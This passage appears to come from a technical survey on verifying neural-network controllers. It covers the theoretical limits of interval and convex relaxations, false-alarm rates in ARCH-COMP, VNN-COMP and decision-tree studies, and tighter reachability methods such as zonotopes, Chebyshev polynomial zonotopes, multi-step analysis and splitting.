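Treating several layers jointly does not restore completeness either. Even a verifier that can treat 99% of a network's layers jointly has unbounded errors on some networks. Mao and colleagues prove this by inserting layers that copy their inputs, until the two halves of the counterexample are too far apart for the verifier to treat jointly. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it does not show that joint relaxations do badly on trained controllers, because nobody would design a controller this way.

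Splitting restores completeness. If the pieces are small enough that each stays convex through every layer, the joint relaxation is exact on each piece. Mao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, splitting with the best joint relaxation never needs more pieces than splitting with a neuron-by-neuron relaxation, and in one example it needs exponentially fewer. But each piece usually takes more computation to bound with the joint relaxation, so the theorem doesn't show which method is faster on a typical controller.

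### Limits that retraining cannot remove

The barrier concerns the analysis of a given network. A different network might behave the same way and be easier to verify, as with the single neuron that computes u = −x. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves that changing the network does not always help.

In their example, a network must output a negative number at −2, a positive one at 0 and a negative one at 2, and must keep the same sign for all inputs less than 1 away from each point. The function 1 − |x| does this. Written as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), it has interval bounds of [1 − 2r, 1] for inputs in [−r, r], although its true range is [1 − r, 1]. Interval arithmetic can therefore prove that the output is positive only for r below 0.5.

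A better network has a flat top between −0.9 and 0.9 and falls steeply on both sides, crossing zero at −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic can be exact on the flat part. But if r = 0.95, the interval includes part of both slopes. Interval arithmetic adds the two drops as if both happened at the same input, so its lower bound is 0, although the true minimum is half the height of the flat top. Steeper sides move the point of failure closer to r = 1 but never remove it.

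The proof covers every ReLU network. A continuous function with the required signs must be zero at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a network takes the same value at two points, there is an interval strictly between them for which the output range computed by interval arithmetic includes that value. Here the value is 0, but the true outputs on that interval are all positive, so the verifier raises a false alarm.

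Networks with one hidden layer face a stricter limit. Suppose points are spaced 2 apart with alternating signs, and interval arithmetic need only prove that the output has the right sign within a distance α of each. No network with one hidden layer allows such a proof for 2/α + 5 or more points, which is 9 or more for α = 0.5. Such networks can still classify any number of these points correctly. The proof fails because each change of sign needs neurons that bend the graph up or down. Their slopes partly cancel in the function, but interval arithmetic adds the absolute values of the slopes, just as it replaced A by |A| in the rotating system.

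Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, ask the same question of tighter methods. They call an analysis precise if its bounds are exact for every box of inputs. For piecewise linear functions of one variable, the table shows whether every function of a given shape has some network with a precise analysis:

| Method | Rising or falling throughout | Convex | Any shape |
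|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Yes | No | No |
| Linear bounds, slope always 0 or always 1 | Yes | Yes | Left open |
| Triangle | Yes | Yes | Left open |
| Neurons of a layer jointly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With two variables, even the triangle relaxation cannot give exact bounds for max(x, y), whichever finite network computes it. Every such network has points on the line x = y near which neurons switch only on that line. Near such a point, the network's triangle bound is at least as loose as that of y + ReLU(x − y), which is too high. Yet the exact maximum over a box is easy to find, because the function never decreases in either variable and so reaches its maximum at the upper corner.

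For joint relaxations, Mao and colleagues prove a weaker positive result in several variables. Given any piecewise linear function and one chosen input set, they construct a network that computes the function and that the best joint relaxation bounds exactly on that set. They do this by appending neurons that clip the output to its exact range. Clipping would also make interval arithmetic exact on that set, and it requires knowing the range that the verifier is supposed to compute.

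### Networks that intervals bound almost exactly

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, prove a theorem that seems to contradict these limits. Let f be any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and δ any positive error. Then there is a ReLU network n such that, for every box B in the region,

[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ n#(B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ],

where l and u are the true minimum and maximum of f on B, and n#(B) is the range that interval arithmetic computes for the network. The computed range therefore extends beyond the true one by at most δ at either end.

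The construction cuts the graph of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2. For each slice, part of the network returns roughly 1 where f is above the slice and 0 where f is below it. This part sums "bumps", each of which equals 1 on one box of a fine grid and drops to 0 just outside. Interval arithmetic may greatly overestimate the sum where bumps overlap, but the next neurons clip it at 1. The output is exactly 1 for slices well below the minimum of f on B and exactly 0 for slices well above the maximum, so only two slices at each end of the range can add an error.

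The theorem and the limits are consistent. We can build a network to meet any tolerance δ chosen in advance, but no single network meets every tolerance. The theorem applies when we choose δ before building the network, whereas Mirman and colleagues start with a finished network and look for an interval on which it fails. In their three-point example, widening the flat top to ±0.99 moves the first failure from r = 0.95 to r = 0.995.

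The precision of the bounds depends on how a network computes its function, as it did with u = −x. Baader, Mirman and Vechev give two networks that compute the same function, which falls from 1 to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Interval arithmetic bounds the output of one by [0, 1.5] and that of the other by [0, 1], which is the exact range.

The error can even be zero on a computer. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) proves a version of the theorem for floating-point numbers, in which a network reproduces any rounded target function exactly and interval arithmetic can verify it. This does not contradict the three-point result either, because the proof of that result relies on continuity and a computer has only finitely many numbers.

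### What the existence theorem leaves open

The network that Baader, Mirman and Vechev construct may be enormous. Their grid is so fine that f changes by at most δ/2 between neighbouring points. If f has a slope of at most 1 and δ is 0.1, a region of width 1 needs 20 cells along each axis. With four state variables there are 160,000 cells, which can be combined into almost two billion different boxes, and the construction may use a separate bump for each box. Smaller networks may exist for many functions, but if P ≠ NP, Wang and colleagues' hardness result rules out an efficient general method for building them. With such a method, we could convert any network into an easily verified counterpart and run interval arithmetic on that to find the original network's range quickly.

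The theorem also doesn't show that training would find such a network. The researchers who proved the theorem conclude that if training doesn't find one, either the network was too small or the optimiser failed.

In a closed loop the error δ recurs at every step, so it replaces c, the new error per step, in the earlier model of accumulating surplus. If existing surplus grows by a factor of 1.273 per step, as in the rotating system, keeping the total below 0.1 after 20 steps requires a δ of about 0.0002. By the rule above, the grid then needs roughly 9,000 cells along each axis instead of 20.

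Even an exact range for the action may not be enough to prevent a false alarm. In the machine x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), the interval for the action was already exact for u = −x, and the surplus came from adding it to the range of x. The sum of two intervals is at least as wide as either of them, so for any network the computed set of next states has a width of at least 2, the width of the initial set. The requirement that x be within 0.6 of zero allows a width of only 1.2. A verifier that passes only an interval of actions to the machine will therefore reject every controller for this task unless it splits the initial set. For u = −x, four equal pieces are enough.

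## Tests on fixed controllers: how many failures are false alarms

The theorems don't establish how often verifiers raise false alarms in practice. In experiments on finished controllers, false alarms made up under 2% of failures in one test and more than two thirds in another. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers tested and how they counted false alarms.

### How to classify a failure

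A proof from another verifier shows that a failure was a false alarm. A real counterexample from a falsifier, a program that searches for violations by simulation or optimisation, shows that it was justified. Without either, the failure stays unresolved. An experiment with n failures, of which F are known to be false and R are known to be real, therefore gives only a range for the share of false alarms:

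F/n ≤ share ≤ (n − R)/n.

A tighter verifier can raise the lower end of this range, and a better falsifier can reduce the upper end. Simulations that find no violation change neither end. If one starting state in a thousand leads to a violation, a thousand runs from random starting states will find no violation more than a third of the time.

### The ARCH-COMP results

The broadest test of this kind is ARCH-COMP, the yearly comparison that Sasaki and colleagues present for 2026. Its 12 problems make 23 cases, because some problems have several controllers or starting conditions. The 2026 edition has four verifiers. A fifth, NNV, took part the year before, and Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, give its results. Counting the entries in the two reports gives:

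| Verifier | Proved safe | Violation shown | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| NNV (2025) | 9 | 6 | 8 |

The rows have different totals because some teams gave no result for some cases. JuliaReach's third failure, on one of two navigation controllers, appears only in its team's comments. NNV's eight failures are the cases left over from its 15 listed results, and the 2025 report describes all eight as unknown "due to the conservativeness of the approach".

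The four verifiers that took part in both years returned the same verdicts each time. The main change in 2026 was speed. JuliaReach, for example, cut the time for its proof of the less robust double-pendulum controller from 40 minutes to 14.

Some of the proofs cover less than the original problem. CORA's 14 include one for balancing a pole on a cart, but its developers first cut the range of each of the four state variables to 40% of its length, which left 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, of the original volume. Eight of the 23 cases come from a single problem, in which an aircraft has to stay more than 100 feet above or below another one. The full requirement allows the pilot to choose from several accelerations at every step, but the teams checked only two fixed rules, always choosing the middle acceleration and always choosing the worst one.

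Comparing the verifiers with each other settles most of the failures:

| Case | No verdict from | Other evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum, less robust | CORA, NNV | Proofs by CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach | False alarm |
| Quadrotor | JuliaReach, NNV | Proofs by CORA and CROWN-Reach | False alarm |
| Navigation, standard controller | JuliaReach, NNV | Proofs by CORA and CROWN-Reach | False alarm |
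| Car reaching a small target | NNV | Proofs by three verifiers | False alarm |
| Attitude control | NNV | Proofs by three verifiers | False alarm |
| Double pendulum, more robust | NNV | Violating runs from three verifiers | Real |
| Spacecraft docking | CORA, JuliaReach, NNV | None | Unresolved |
| Pole on a cart, full initial set | CROWN-Reach, NNV | None | Unresolved |

(CROWN-Reach's entry in the last row is named "Balancing", which presumably means the pole on the cart.) Of the 14 failures, eight are false alarms, one is real and five are unresolved. If the verifiers that found the proofs are sound, between 57% and 93% of the failures are false alarms. Conservativeness cannot explain all eight of NNV's failures, because one of them is real. The more robust double-pendulum controller is unsafe, so even a perfectly tight verifier would have found no proof.

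The share of CORA's failures that are false alarms depends heavily on how failures are counted. Its developers simulate random runs before they attempt a proof, so the seven unsafe cases never count as failed proofs. Of the two failed proofs, one is a false alarm and the other is unresolved, which puts the share between 50% and 100%. Without the simulations, CORA would also have failed on the seven unsafe cases, for a total of nine failures, and the share would be between 11% and 22%.

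All seven unsafe cases were easy to detect. CORA and CROWN-Reach both took less than seven seconds on each one, and JuliaReach found the airplane's violation by starting every variable at its highest permitted value. A controller that fails from only a few unusual starts would be more likely to be labeled "unknown". ARCH-COMP has no confirmed example of such a controller, so it provides little evidence about how many unresolved failures are real.

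The quadrotor benchmark gives a particularly clear example of a false alarm. The controller has to bring the aircraft to a target height and keep it there, and six of the twelve state variables may start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. JuliaReach could prove that the controller does this only after its developers made each of the six ranges a hundred times narrower, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume. CORA proved it for the full set in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach also proved it for the full set, but took 58 minutes and had to split the set into 1,024 pieces. The amount a team has to shrink the initial set is therefore a poor measure of how close the controller is to failing.

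This matters for the spacecraft-docking problem, where JuliaReach succeeds with half the range of initial velocities. Given that success, the safety margin for the full range could still be comfortable, small or zero. CORA's developers report that the simulations look stable while the computed set "explodes over time". The organisers attribute the difficulty to the speed limit, which is a nonlinear requirement. But CORA computes its reachable sets from the controller and the dynamics, so the requirement alone would not make them explode. The spacecraft's own motion is linear in this model, so the surplus in the computed set probably begins with the network, which has two layers of 256 neurons, and grows as the network's output changes the motion and the motion changes the network's input.

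The organisers suspect that the cart-pole problem is difficult because the controller acts so often. It acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, making 500 decisions, while no other problem in the collection needs more than 50. The requirement is also strict, since the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular velocity must all stay within 0.001 of zero after eight seconds.

Even a successful proof can depend on how much effort a team spends. For the single pendulum, NNV divided the initial set into 1,400 pieces and took 99 seconds. JuliaReach used 12 pieces, and CROWN-Reach took less than a second. With a limit of 100 pieces, NNV might well have raised another false alarm. The teams also adjust their settings to each problem, and the 12 problems have been the same since 2024. A user with a new controller and default settings will probably get more false alarms than the table shows.

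The verifiers contradict each other on only two problems. On both, immrax reports a violation and the other verifiers that solved the problem find a proof. For the single pendulum, immrax's assumption of continuous control explains the difference. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues give the same explanation for the attitude controller and write that immrax found a counterexample. But the immrax team's comments describe a proof in both years and show no violating run. The problem description may have added to the confusion, because it states the aim as showing that the requirement does *not* hold. Without a violating run, the violation marked in the table is weak evidence that the controller is unsafe under either assumption.

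### How VNN-COMP scores an unknown answer

ARCH-COMP's organisers deliberately do not rank the verifiers, but those of VNN-COMP, the competition for networks in isolation, do. VNN-COMP's scores give developers a reason to prefer some errors to others. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of benchmarks. The teams had to choose their settings before the organisers published the final tests, so they had less opportunity than the ARCH-COMP teams to tune a verifier to a particular problem.

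In the scoring that Ladner and colleagues describe, a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so one wrong answer cancels 15 correct ones. When a false alarm ends in "unknown", the team misses only the 10 points it could have earned.

These rules strongly reward caution, but they don't make every guess a bad bet. If a team believes with probability p that a property holds, claiming so without a proof has an expected score of

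10p − 150(1 − p) = 160p − 150.

This is positive if p exceeds 93.75%. The actual threshold could be lower, because a wrong claim of safety goes unnoticed unless another verifier supplies a counterexample. A sound verifier never guesses, but the scores alone don't distinguish it from a program that guesses with well-calibrated confidence. The competition has to rely on the participants' methods to tell them apart.

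A proof and a counterexample earn the same number of points, so teams have a reason to build good falsifiers as well as tight verifiers. This helps anyone who wants to classify failures. But the score doesn't measure false alarms, because a verifier gets zero both for a safe network it could not prove safe and for an unsafe one on which it found no violation.

### Decision trees: simulating the unproved regions

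König and colleagues measured the share of false alarms more directly, using decision-tree controllers. In one of their problems, the underpowered car in the valley must reach the top within 200 steps. For each of six controllers, they divided the range of starting positions into 1,024 regions, or 6,144 in all. Their verifier found a proof for 3,407 regions and none for the other 2,737. They then simulated 1,024 runs from every region.

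In 2,698 of the unproved regions, at least one simulated run missed the goal, so these failures are real. Only the other 39, or 1.4% of the unproved regions, can be false alarms, and some of those may contain a failing start that the simulations missed. Such misses are unlikely to be common, because the car always starts at rest and only its position varies. Each region is about 0.0002 wide, so 1,024 evenly spaced starts would be about 0.0000002 apart.

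The main experiments by König and colleagues support this result. These used 16,384 regions over the same range, 16 times as many, and the share of regions with a proof was 55.7%, compared with 55.5% in the coarser test. If large regions had caused many of the failures, the finer division should have raised this share much more.

Several features of this test favour the verifier. The initial set is a short line, which the researchers divided into very small pieces. Training rewarded reaching the top quickly, so successful runs tend to finish well before the deadline, which leaves the verifier some room for error. König and colleagues also included unfinished controllers, accepting any that reached the goal in at least 10% of its runs, so there were plenty of real failures to find.

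The share of false alarms also depends on the size of the regions being counted. A region counts as a real failure if even one start in it fails. If König and colleagues had treated the whole range as one region, all six controllers would have counted as real failures, and the share of false alarms would have been zero.

### The pole on a cart: small errors that add up

König and colleagues measured how much excess width their verifier adds in a single step for a pole on a cart, using a different model from the one in ARCH-COMP. They drew 18,581 boxes at random from the verification of seven controllers, moved each forward one step with interval arithmetic, and compared the result with the smallest box around the true next states, which they estimated by dense sampling. The median excess was between 0.001% and 0.02% of the width, depending on the state variable. Sampling can only underestimate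 the true range, so the real excess is, if anything, smaller.

An excess of 0.02% per step would be harmless on its own, since it would widen a box by only about 4% over 200 steps. But the measurement leaves out the wrapping effect, because it compares one box with another. In the rotating system, interval arithmetic finds the smallest possible box at every step, so the measured excess would be zero even though the boxes keep growing.

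König and colleagues point to another cause, the decision boundaries described earlier. Each time a box slightly crosses a boundary of the tree, the verifier has to follow an extra piece, even if the cart cannot reach any state in it.

They also tested how much the accumulated error matters. For 18 controllers, they took the part of the initial set that led to the first reported violation, cut it into 16 smaller boxes and verified each one. In 16 of 21 cases, all the smaller boxes passed the step at which the violation was reported. Since the verifier is sound, no starting point in that part could have violated the requirement at that step. At least 76% of the reported violations were therefore false alarms, even though the median excess in a single step was tiny.

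This does not make the controllers safe, because they may still fail later. In a separate test, König and colleagues examined 21 decision trees extracted from a trained network with a method called VIPER. The verifier proved none of them safe for 200 steps. A search through 100 million sampled starts found real violations for 20 of the 21, so at most one of these failures is a false alarm about the controller as a whole. But most of the 21 were poor controllers. Only three kept the pole up for nearly the maximum time on average, so a verifier could have correctly rejected nearly all the others without being very precise.

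A verifier can therefore be right that a controller will fail within 200 steps but wrong about when and from where. That error may not matter to somebody deciding whether to use the controller, but it matters to anyone who wants to repair it.

### A gap that grows with the horizon

Lin and colleagues measured how NNV's surplus grows over time in an experiment that compared it with their own verifier, RoVer-CoRe. RoVer-CoRe uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which works backwards from failure. For each point on a grid of states, it computes how close the system could come to a collision in the worst case. It does not have to enclose a moving set in a box or zonotope, so the wrapping effect does not arise.

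In the test, a rover moves at one metre per second towards a goal, with a round obstacle of radius one metre in its path. A network with two layers of 128 neurons steers it. The rover's estimate of its position may be wrong by half a metre along each axis, and its estimate of its heading by 0.1 radians. Each verifier computed the set of states from which it could not rule out a collision within a given time. A smaller set means the verifier proved more states safe.

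| Horizon | Volume of NNV's set (m²·rad) | Volume of RoVer-CoRe's set (m²·rad) | Ratio | Least share of false alarms in NNV's set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 50.9 | 27.4 | 1.86 | 46% |
| 1 s | 94.9 | 39.9 | 2.38 | 58% |
| 1.5 s | 162.2 | 58.1 | 2.79 | 64% |
| 2 s | 260.9 | 82.8 | 3.15 | 68% |
| 2.5 s | 365.3 | 115.3 | 3.17 | 68% |

The last column gives the lower limits on the false-alarm rate that these ratios imply. If every state outside RoVer-CoRe's set is indeed safe, the states that only NNV fails to prove safe are false alarms. They make up at least 46% (1 − 27.4/50.9) of NNV's unproved volume at half a second and at least 68% at 2.5 seconds. The true share is probably higher, because RoVer-CoRe also encloses the network's possible actions in a box, so its own set includes some safe states.

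Some caution is needed because Lin and colleagues compare their own method with a competitor's, on one obstacle and one network. The grid solution is also a numerical approximation, with points 0.2 metres apart in one direction, so a "safe" result is slightly weaker than a strict proof.

Lin and colleagues attribute the growing gap to the wrapping effect, since they ran NNV in a mode that puts a new box around the set at every step. They also tried a tighter mode without these boxes, which reduced the ratio at one second from 2.38 to 2.04. That removes only about a quarter of NNV's extra volume, so the rest must have other causes, such as the approximation of the network or the dynamics. The tighter mode became impractical beyond about one second because the number of separate sets grew exponentially, so it could not be used to measure how much of the later growth comes from boxing.

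The grid method would not work for telling false alarms from real failures in most of the ARCH-COMP problems. A grid with 100 points along each axis has a million points for three state variables, but 10²⁴ for the quadrotor's twelve.

### Why no single rate applies

The choice of verifier matters: in the ARCH-COMP table, NNV left eight of the 23 cases unresolved and CORA left two. For some combinations of verifier and network, there has been no rate to report because the verifier could not analyse that type of network. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* reports that, as of 2022, Verisig 2.0 could not analyse ReLU networks and Sherlock could analyse only ReLU networks.

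Surplus accumulates over the horizon, as NNV's results for the rover show, so the problem may not appear at all over a short one. König and colleagues' verifier proved six decision-tree controllers for the pole on a cart safe for ten steps, but could not prove any of them safe for 200.

The number of false alarms also depends on the network. The one-variable example showed the effect of steepness. ARCH-COMP's networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, so its results provide little guidance for larger ones.

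The share of failures that are false alarms also depends, less obviously, on how many real failures there are to find. For the car in the valley, at most 1.4% of the *failures* were false alarms, and the verifier failed on at most 39 of 3,446 *safe* regions, or 1.1%. These two rates are easy to confuse, but they are similar here only because about half the regions were unsafe.

Suppose that the verifier always fails on 1.1% of safe regions and that we test 10,000 regions:

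| Unsafe regions | Real failures | False alarms | Share of failures that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,400 | 4,400 | 62 | 1.4% |
| 100 | 100 | 109 | 52% |
| 0 | 0 | 110 | 100% |

The verifier is equally precise in all three rows, and only the controller improves. In practice the verifier's precision would change too, since a different controller may be easier or harder to analyse. But unless precision improves about as fast as the controller does, false alarms will make up a growing share of the failures during training. A low share measured on an early, unsafe controller is therefore a poor guide to the share near the end of training.

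## Tests of tighter verifiers on an unchanged controller

The rotating system from the worked examples is safe over any horizon, but a verifier that boxes the reachable set after every step raises a false alarm at step 3. A tighter verifier can remove this false alarm without changing the controller. It can enclose the states in a shape that tilts or bends, compute several steps at once, split the initial set into pieces, or work backwards from the unsafe set. All of these take extra computation, and the amount depends as much on the system as on the method.

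### Shapes that tilt and bend

A zonotope has a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, gₘ, called generators. It contains every point

c + ξ₁g₁ + … + ξₘgₘ, with each ξ between −1 and 1.

The verifier can compute the image of a zonotope under a linear map exactly by applying the map to the centre and to each generator. The initial square of the rotating system has the generators (1, 0) and (0, 1). After one step they are (0.636, 0.636) and (−0.636, 0.636), and after two steps they are (0, 0.81) and (−0.81, 0). The half-width along an axis is the sum of the absolute values of the generators' components along that axis, which gives the true values of 1.27 after one step and 0.81 after two. The zonotope still has only two generators after a thousand steps, so removing the false alarm takes almost no extra computation.

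In a more realistic closed loop, the network and the nonlinear dynamics add some error at every step, which the verifier has to store as new generators. If each step of the rotating system adds an error of up to 0.01 in each variable, these errors never add up to more than 0.12 with a zonotope. With boxes, they add 4.5 to the half-width after twenty steps, on top of the much larger excess caused by the boxing itself. But the zonotope gains two generators per step and has 42 after twenty steps. Verifiers limit the number by replacing the smallest generators with a box, which brings back a little wrapping. König and colleagues allow at most 24 generators.

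A ReLU bends the set. Star sets can follow this exactly, unlike zonotopes, because they also allow linear inequalities between the ξ's. If a neuron's input can be positive or negative, the verifier cuts the star where the input is zero and continues with two stars, on each of which the neuron is linear. This is exact, but the number of stars can double at every such neuron. Enclosing all the possible actions in one convex set before passing them to the machine takes less computation, but the resulting error can accumulate quickly when the initial set is large (Jiang, 2023, *Verifying AI-Controlled Hybrid Systems*). Both problems arose with NNV, which uses star sets, in the rover test by Lin and colleagues.

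A hybrid zonotope keeps all the branches in a single object. Besides the ordinary ξ's, it has some that can only be −1 or 1, and each of these records whether one neuron is active. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, use this to compute exact reachable sets for networks with an internal memory. Each neuron whose sign is uncertain adds four ordinary generators, one two-valued generator and three equations, so the description grows only in proportion to the number of such neurons. The exponential work is left to the final check, where a solver must determine whether any combination of the two-valued variables leads to an unsafe state.

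Zhang and Xu also let the user limit the number of two-valued variables. For a neuron with input in [a, b], the triangle relaxation has area −ab/2. The verifier ranks the uncertain neurons by this area, treats those with the largest triangles exactly and relaxes the rest. Treating more neurons exactly can only shrink the set, and treating all of them exactly makes the verifier complete. In a test with two carts joined by springs and dampers, the number of uncertain neurons rose from 3 to 9 over four steps, and Zhang and Xu compared the exact sets with those computed under a limit of two. The networks had only 12 memory units in total, and Zhang and Xu give no computing times, so the test doesn't show how the method would perform on a controller of ordinary size. One of the two networks modeled the carts, so even the exact sets are only approximate for the physical equations that network imitates.

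### Polynomials for curved dynamics

Smooth nonlinear dynamics also bend the set. A polynomial zonotope can represent curved sets because it includes powers and products of the ξ's. For example, the points (ξ, ξ²) form a curve that an ordinary zonotope can only enclose. Sums and products of polynomial zonotopes are exact, so the term v cos θ in a vehicle model causes an error only through the cosine. The verifier replaces the cosine with a polynomial and adds an interval large enough to cover the difference. A Taylor model, an older tool, also consists of a polynomial and an error interval.

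The choice of polynomial can matter a great deal. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, point out that nearly all current methods use Taylor polynomials, which match a function's derivatives at a single point. A Taylor polynomial is very accurate near that point, but adding terms helps only within the distance to the nearest point in the complex plane where the function becomes infinite. Many networks use the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), as a smooth alternative to the ReLU. Its denominator is zero at x = ±πi, so adding terms to a Taylor polynomial around 0 helps only for |x| below π.

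A Chebyshev polynomial approximation instead fits the function over the whole interval. Xie and Alanwar compare the largest errors for the sigmoid on [−4, 4], and include Bernstein polynomials, the kind that ReachNN uses:

| Degree | Taylor | Bernstein | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.059 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.019 | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The sigmoid's values lie between 0 and 1, so the Taylor polynomial is of little use here even at degree 4, and higher degrees make it worse. The problem is worst for steep controllers. The sigmoid σ(x/τ) gets steeper as τ decreases, and its limit is πτ instead of π. The limit is also smallest when the set is centred on the point where the sigmoid switches from low to high.

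The improvement was much smaller in complete closed loops. Xie and Alanwar measured the widest initial set that each method could verify, using degree-4 polynomials and otherwise the same procedure. For TORA, a cart on a spring steadied by a rotating arm, the set was 1.25 to 1.67 times as wide with Chebyshev polynomials when the controllers were sigmoid-type networks. For a car-following problem, it was 1.05 times as wide. The methods gave the same results with a ReLU controller, and also for polynomial dynamics, because neither method has to approximate anything there. Xie and Alanwar attribute the modest gains to a limit in the set representation, which both methods share.

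Even a small gain can turn a false alarm into a proof. In two of Xie and Alanwar's systems, every state variable had to stay within 3.2 of zero for 100 steps and end within 0.5 of zero. The Taylor sets blew up at step 17 in one system and at step 21 in the other, while the Chebyshev sets proved both requirements. Xie and Alanwar had chosen initial sets that were too wide for the Taylor method but narrow enough for the Chebyshev method, so the two cases prove that such false alarms exist but are little evidence of how common they are. Both systems also follow hand-written equations, with no trained network. In a third case, a pendulum, neither method found a proof, although all 50,000 simulated runs were safe.

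### No shape is always best

Zonotopes can do worse than boxes when the controller is a decision tree, even though they are a richer shape. The tree's splits cut a box into two smaller boxes, but the pieces of a tilted zonotope may not be zonotopes and must then be enclosed in new ones. After one step, the reachable set of the rotating system is a square standing on one corner. If a decision boundary runs vertically through its centre, each half is a triangle. The smallest zonotope around a triangle has twice the triangle's area, so each new zonotope is as large as the original square.

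König and colleagues chose boxes for balancing the pole on a cart because those controllers switch actions often, which makes cuts frequent. They chose zonotopes for the car in the valley because its position and velocity depend strongly on each other, and boxes would discard that relation. They do not report how the other shape performed on each problem, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

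The median verification took 180 seconds for the pole and 23 seconds for the car, on different graphics processors. The car's initial set was a line, which the verifier divided into 16,384 pieces, while the pole's was a single box in four dimensions. These times therefore don't show that either shape is faster.

### Several steps in one calculation

Boxes can follow the rotating system exactly if the verifier takes two steps at a time. Two turns of 45 degrees make a quarter turn:

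x1(t+2) = −0.81 x2(t)

x2(t+2) = 0.81 x1(t)

A quarter turn maps an upright box to another upright box, so boxing the result adds no empty corners. Starting from 1, the half-width is 0.81 at step 2 and 0.66 at step 4. For steps 1 and 3, the verifier takes one step from the preceding even step, which gives the correct half-widths of 1.27 and 1.03. Under Revol's rule, boxing after each of two steps applies |A| twice and multiplies the width by 1.62, while boxing only after the second applies |A²| and multiplies it by 0.81.

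This two-step calculation proves that the system is safe at every horizon. At step 2 the box lies inside the initial set, so from then on the system can only do what it could already do from the start. Since steps 1 and 2 are safe, every later step is safe too.

The argument works for other angles too, because a box around a turned square is at most √2 times as wide as the square, whatever the angle. If each step also shrinks the set by a tenth, taking four steps together multiplies the width by at most 0.9⁴ · √2 ≈ 0.93, so the boxes no longer grow.

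With a neural network in the loop, the verifier cannot simply multiply matrices. Akinwande and colleagues describe the usual procedure. For two steps, the verifier encodes two copies of the network and the dynamics, feeds the output of the first copy into the second, and uses a solver to find the smallest and largest final value of each state variable. The intermediate state remains an unknown in the equations, so the verifier doesn't have to enclose it in a box. It still needs rough bounds on the intermediate values, which it can get from a quick step-by-step analysis beforehand.

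The amount of computation grows quickly because each extra step adds another copy of the network. The solver has to determine whether each uncertain neuron is active, and each one can double the number of combinations. With 20 uncertain neurons at each step, there are up to 2²⁰⁰ combinations over ten steps. Akinwande and colleagues therefore never calculate more than ten steps together. For a simple car over 50 steps, they use blocks of ten with a box after each block, so the wrapping effect occurs a few times instead of 50.

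Jiang uses a different form of the idea for machines with linear dynamics. Once the verifier has bounded the possible actions, it recomputes the machine's motion from the original initial set, not from the enclosure at the previous control step. Errors in earlier enclosures then no longer affect the computed motion, though an overestimate of the actions still does.

### Splitting, and its exponential cost

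The verifier can also keep its boxes and cut the initial set into smaller ones. If it cuts each axis of the rotating system into m equal parts, there are m² boxes with a half-width of 1/m. Each box still grows by a factor of 1.273 per step while its centre moves exactly as the system does. The false alarm comes later, but it still comes:

| Parts per axis | Boxes | First false alarm |
|---|---|---|
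| 1 | 1 | Step 3 |
| 2 | 4 | Step 5 |
| 4 | 16 | Step 8 |
| 8 | 64 | Step 11 |
| 16 | 256 | Step 14 |

Halving the width of the boxes again extends the horizon by log 2 / log 1.273, or about 2.9 steps, and requires four times as many boxes. A horizon of 50 steps would require about 7.5 billion boxes. Two-step analysis and zonotopes each need only one set.

The number of boxes grows faster when there are more state variables. In the rotating system, each additional step multiplies it by 1.273², or about 1.62. If boxes grew at the same rate in a system with six variables, the factor would be 1.273⁶, or about 4.25. A verifier can use fewer boxes by splitting only the variables that matter most, but the number still grows exponentially as long as every box keeps expanding.

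Splitting can require far fewer pieces if the verifier stops once they have all returned to a set it has already examined, instead of following them to the end of the horizon. With five parts per axis, none of the 25 boxes extends beyond 0.972 at step 2, so all of them are back inside the initial set, and the argument from the two-step analysis again proves safety for every horizon. With four parts per axis, the boxes extend to 1.0125, so the check narrowly fails at step 2, and they never come back inside afterwards.

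Branch-and-bound automates the cutting. The verifier computes bounds for a piece and discards the piece if the bounds prove it safe. If it finds a real counterexample in the piece, it stops. Otherwise it cuts the piece and repeats this on the parts. Besides cutting the set of states, it can split on a neuron, treating the neuron as active in one part and inactive in the other. For the two-neuron controller u = −x, the cut at x = 0 split both the states and the neurons. Splitting on neurons doesn't reduce the surplus for the rotating system, where it comes entirely from enclosing the output of a linear map in a box.

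The number of pieces can stay moderate on real test problems. In ARCH-COMP, CROWN-Reach needed only 225 pieces for its double pendulum proof and 1,024 for its quadrotor proof, because its linear bounds make each piece grow much less than plain interval arithmetic would.

With a decision tree as the controller, the verifier must split sets even when the user doesn't ask for it, because parts of a set may receive different actions. König and colleagues limit the number of pieces by deleting duplicates and any piece that lies inside another with the same action. These deletions cannot change the verdict, but for controllers from 13 of their training runs on the pole problem, the verifier still ran out of memory before it found either a proof or a possible violation.

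### Refining only where the alarm is false

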